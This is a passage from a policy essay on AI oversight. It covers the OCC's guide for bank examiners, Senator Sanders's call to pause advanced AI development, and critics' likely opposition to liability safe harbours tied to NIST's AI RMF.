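Some organisations already face closer supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, has written a guide for its examiners on judging how banks use AI, which the guide calls "Super Intelligence". OCC (2026) covers many of the same subjects as the AI RMF, including a system's purpose, testing, monitoring, outside suppliers and accountability. Bank managers have a stronger reason to keep good records when an examiner will read them. But banks were used to examiners long before AI, so their experience may not show how software companies would react to inspectors.

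Senator Bernie Sanders wants more than inspection. Giella reports that in December 2026 he called AI a national emergency and urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A better risk framework would not satisfy someone who holds that view, because no amount of documentation would make the most powerful systems acceptable to them.

These critics object to using voluntary standards as a substitute for law. They have not tried to repeal the AI RMF, and the hazard-level plan would give NIST a larger role than it has now. Safe harbours, which limit what injured people can recover, are therefore a more likely target than the framework itself. Governor DeSantis raised a similar objection when he vetoed Florida's data-breach bill. If following the AI RMF let a company escape liability for a serious accident, critics could show the public a specific victim.
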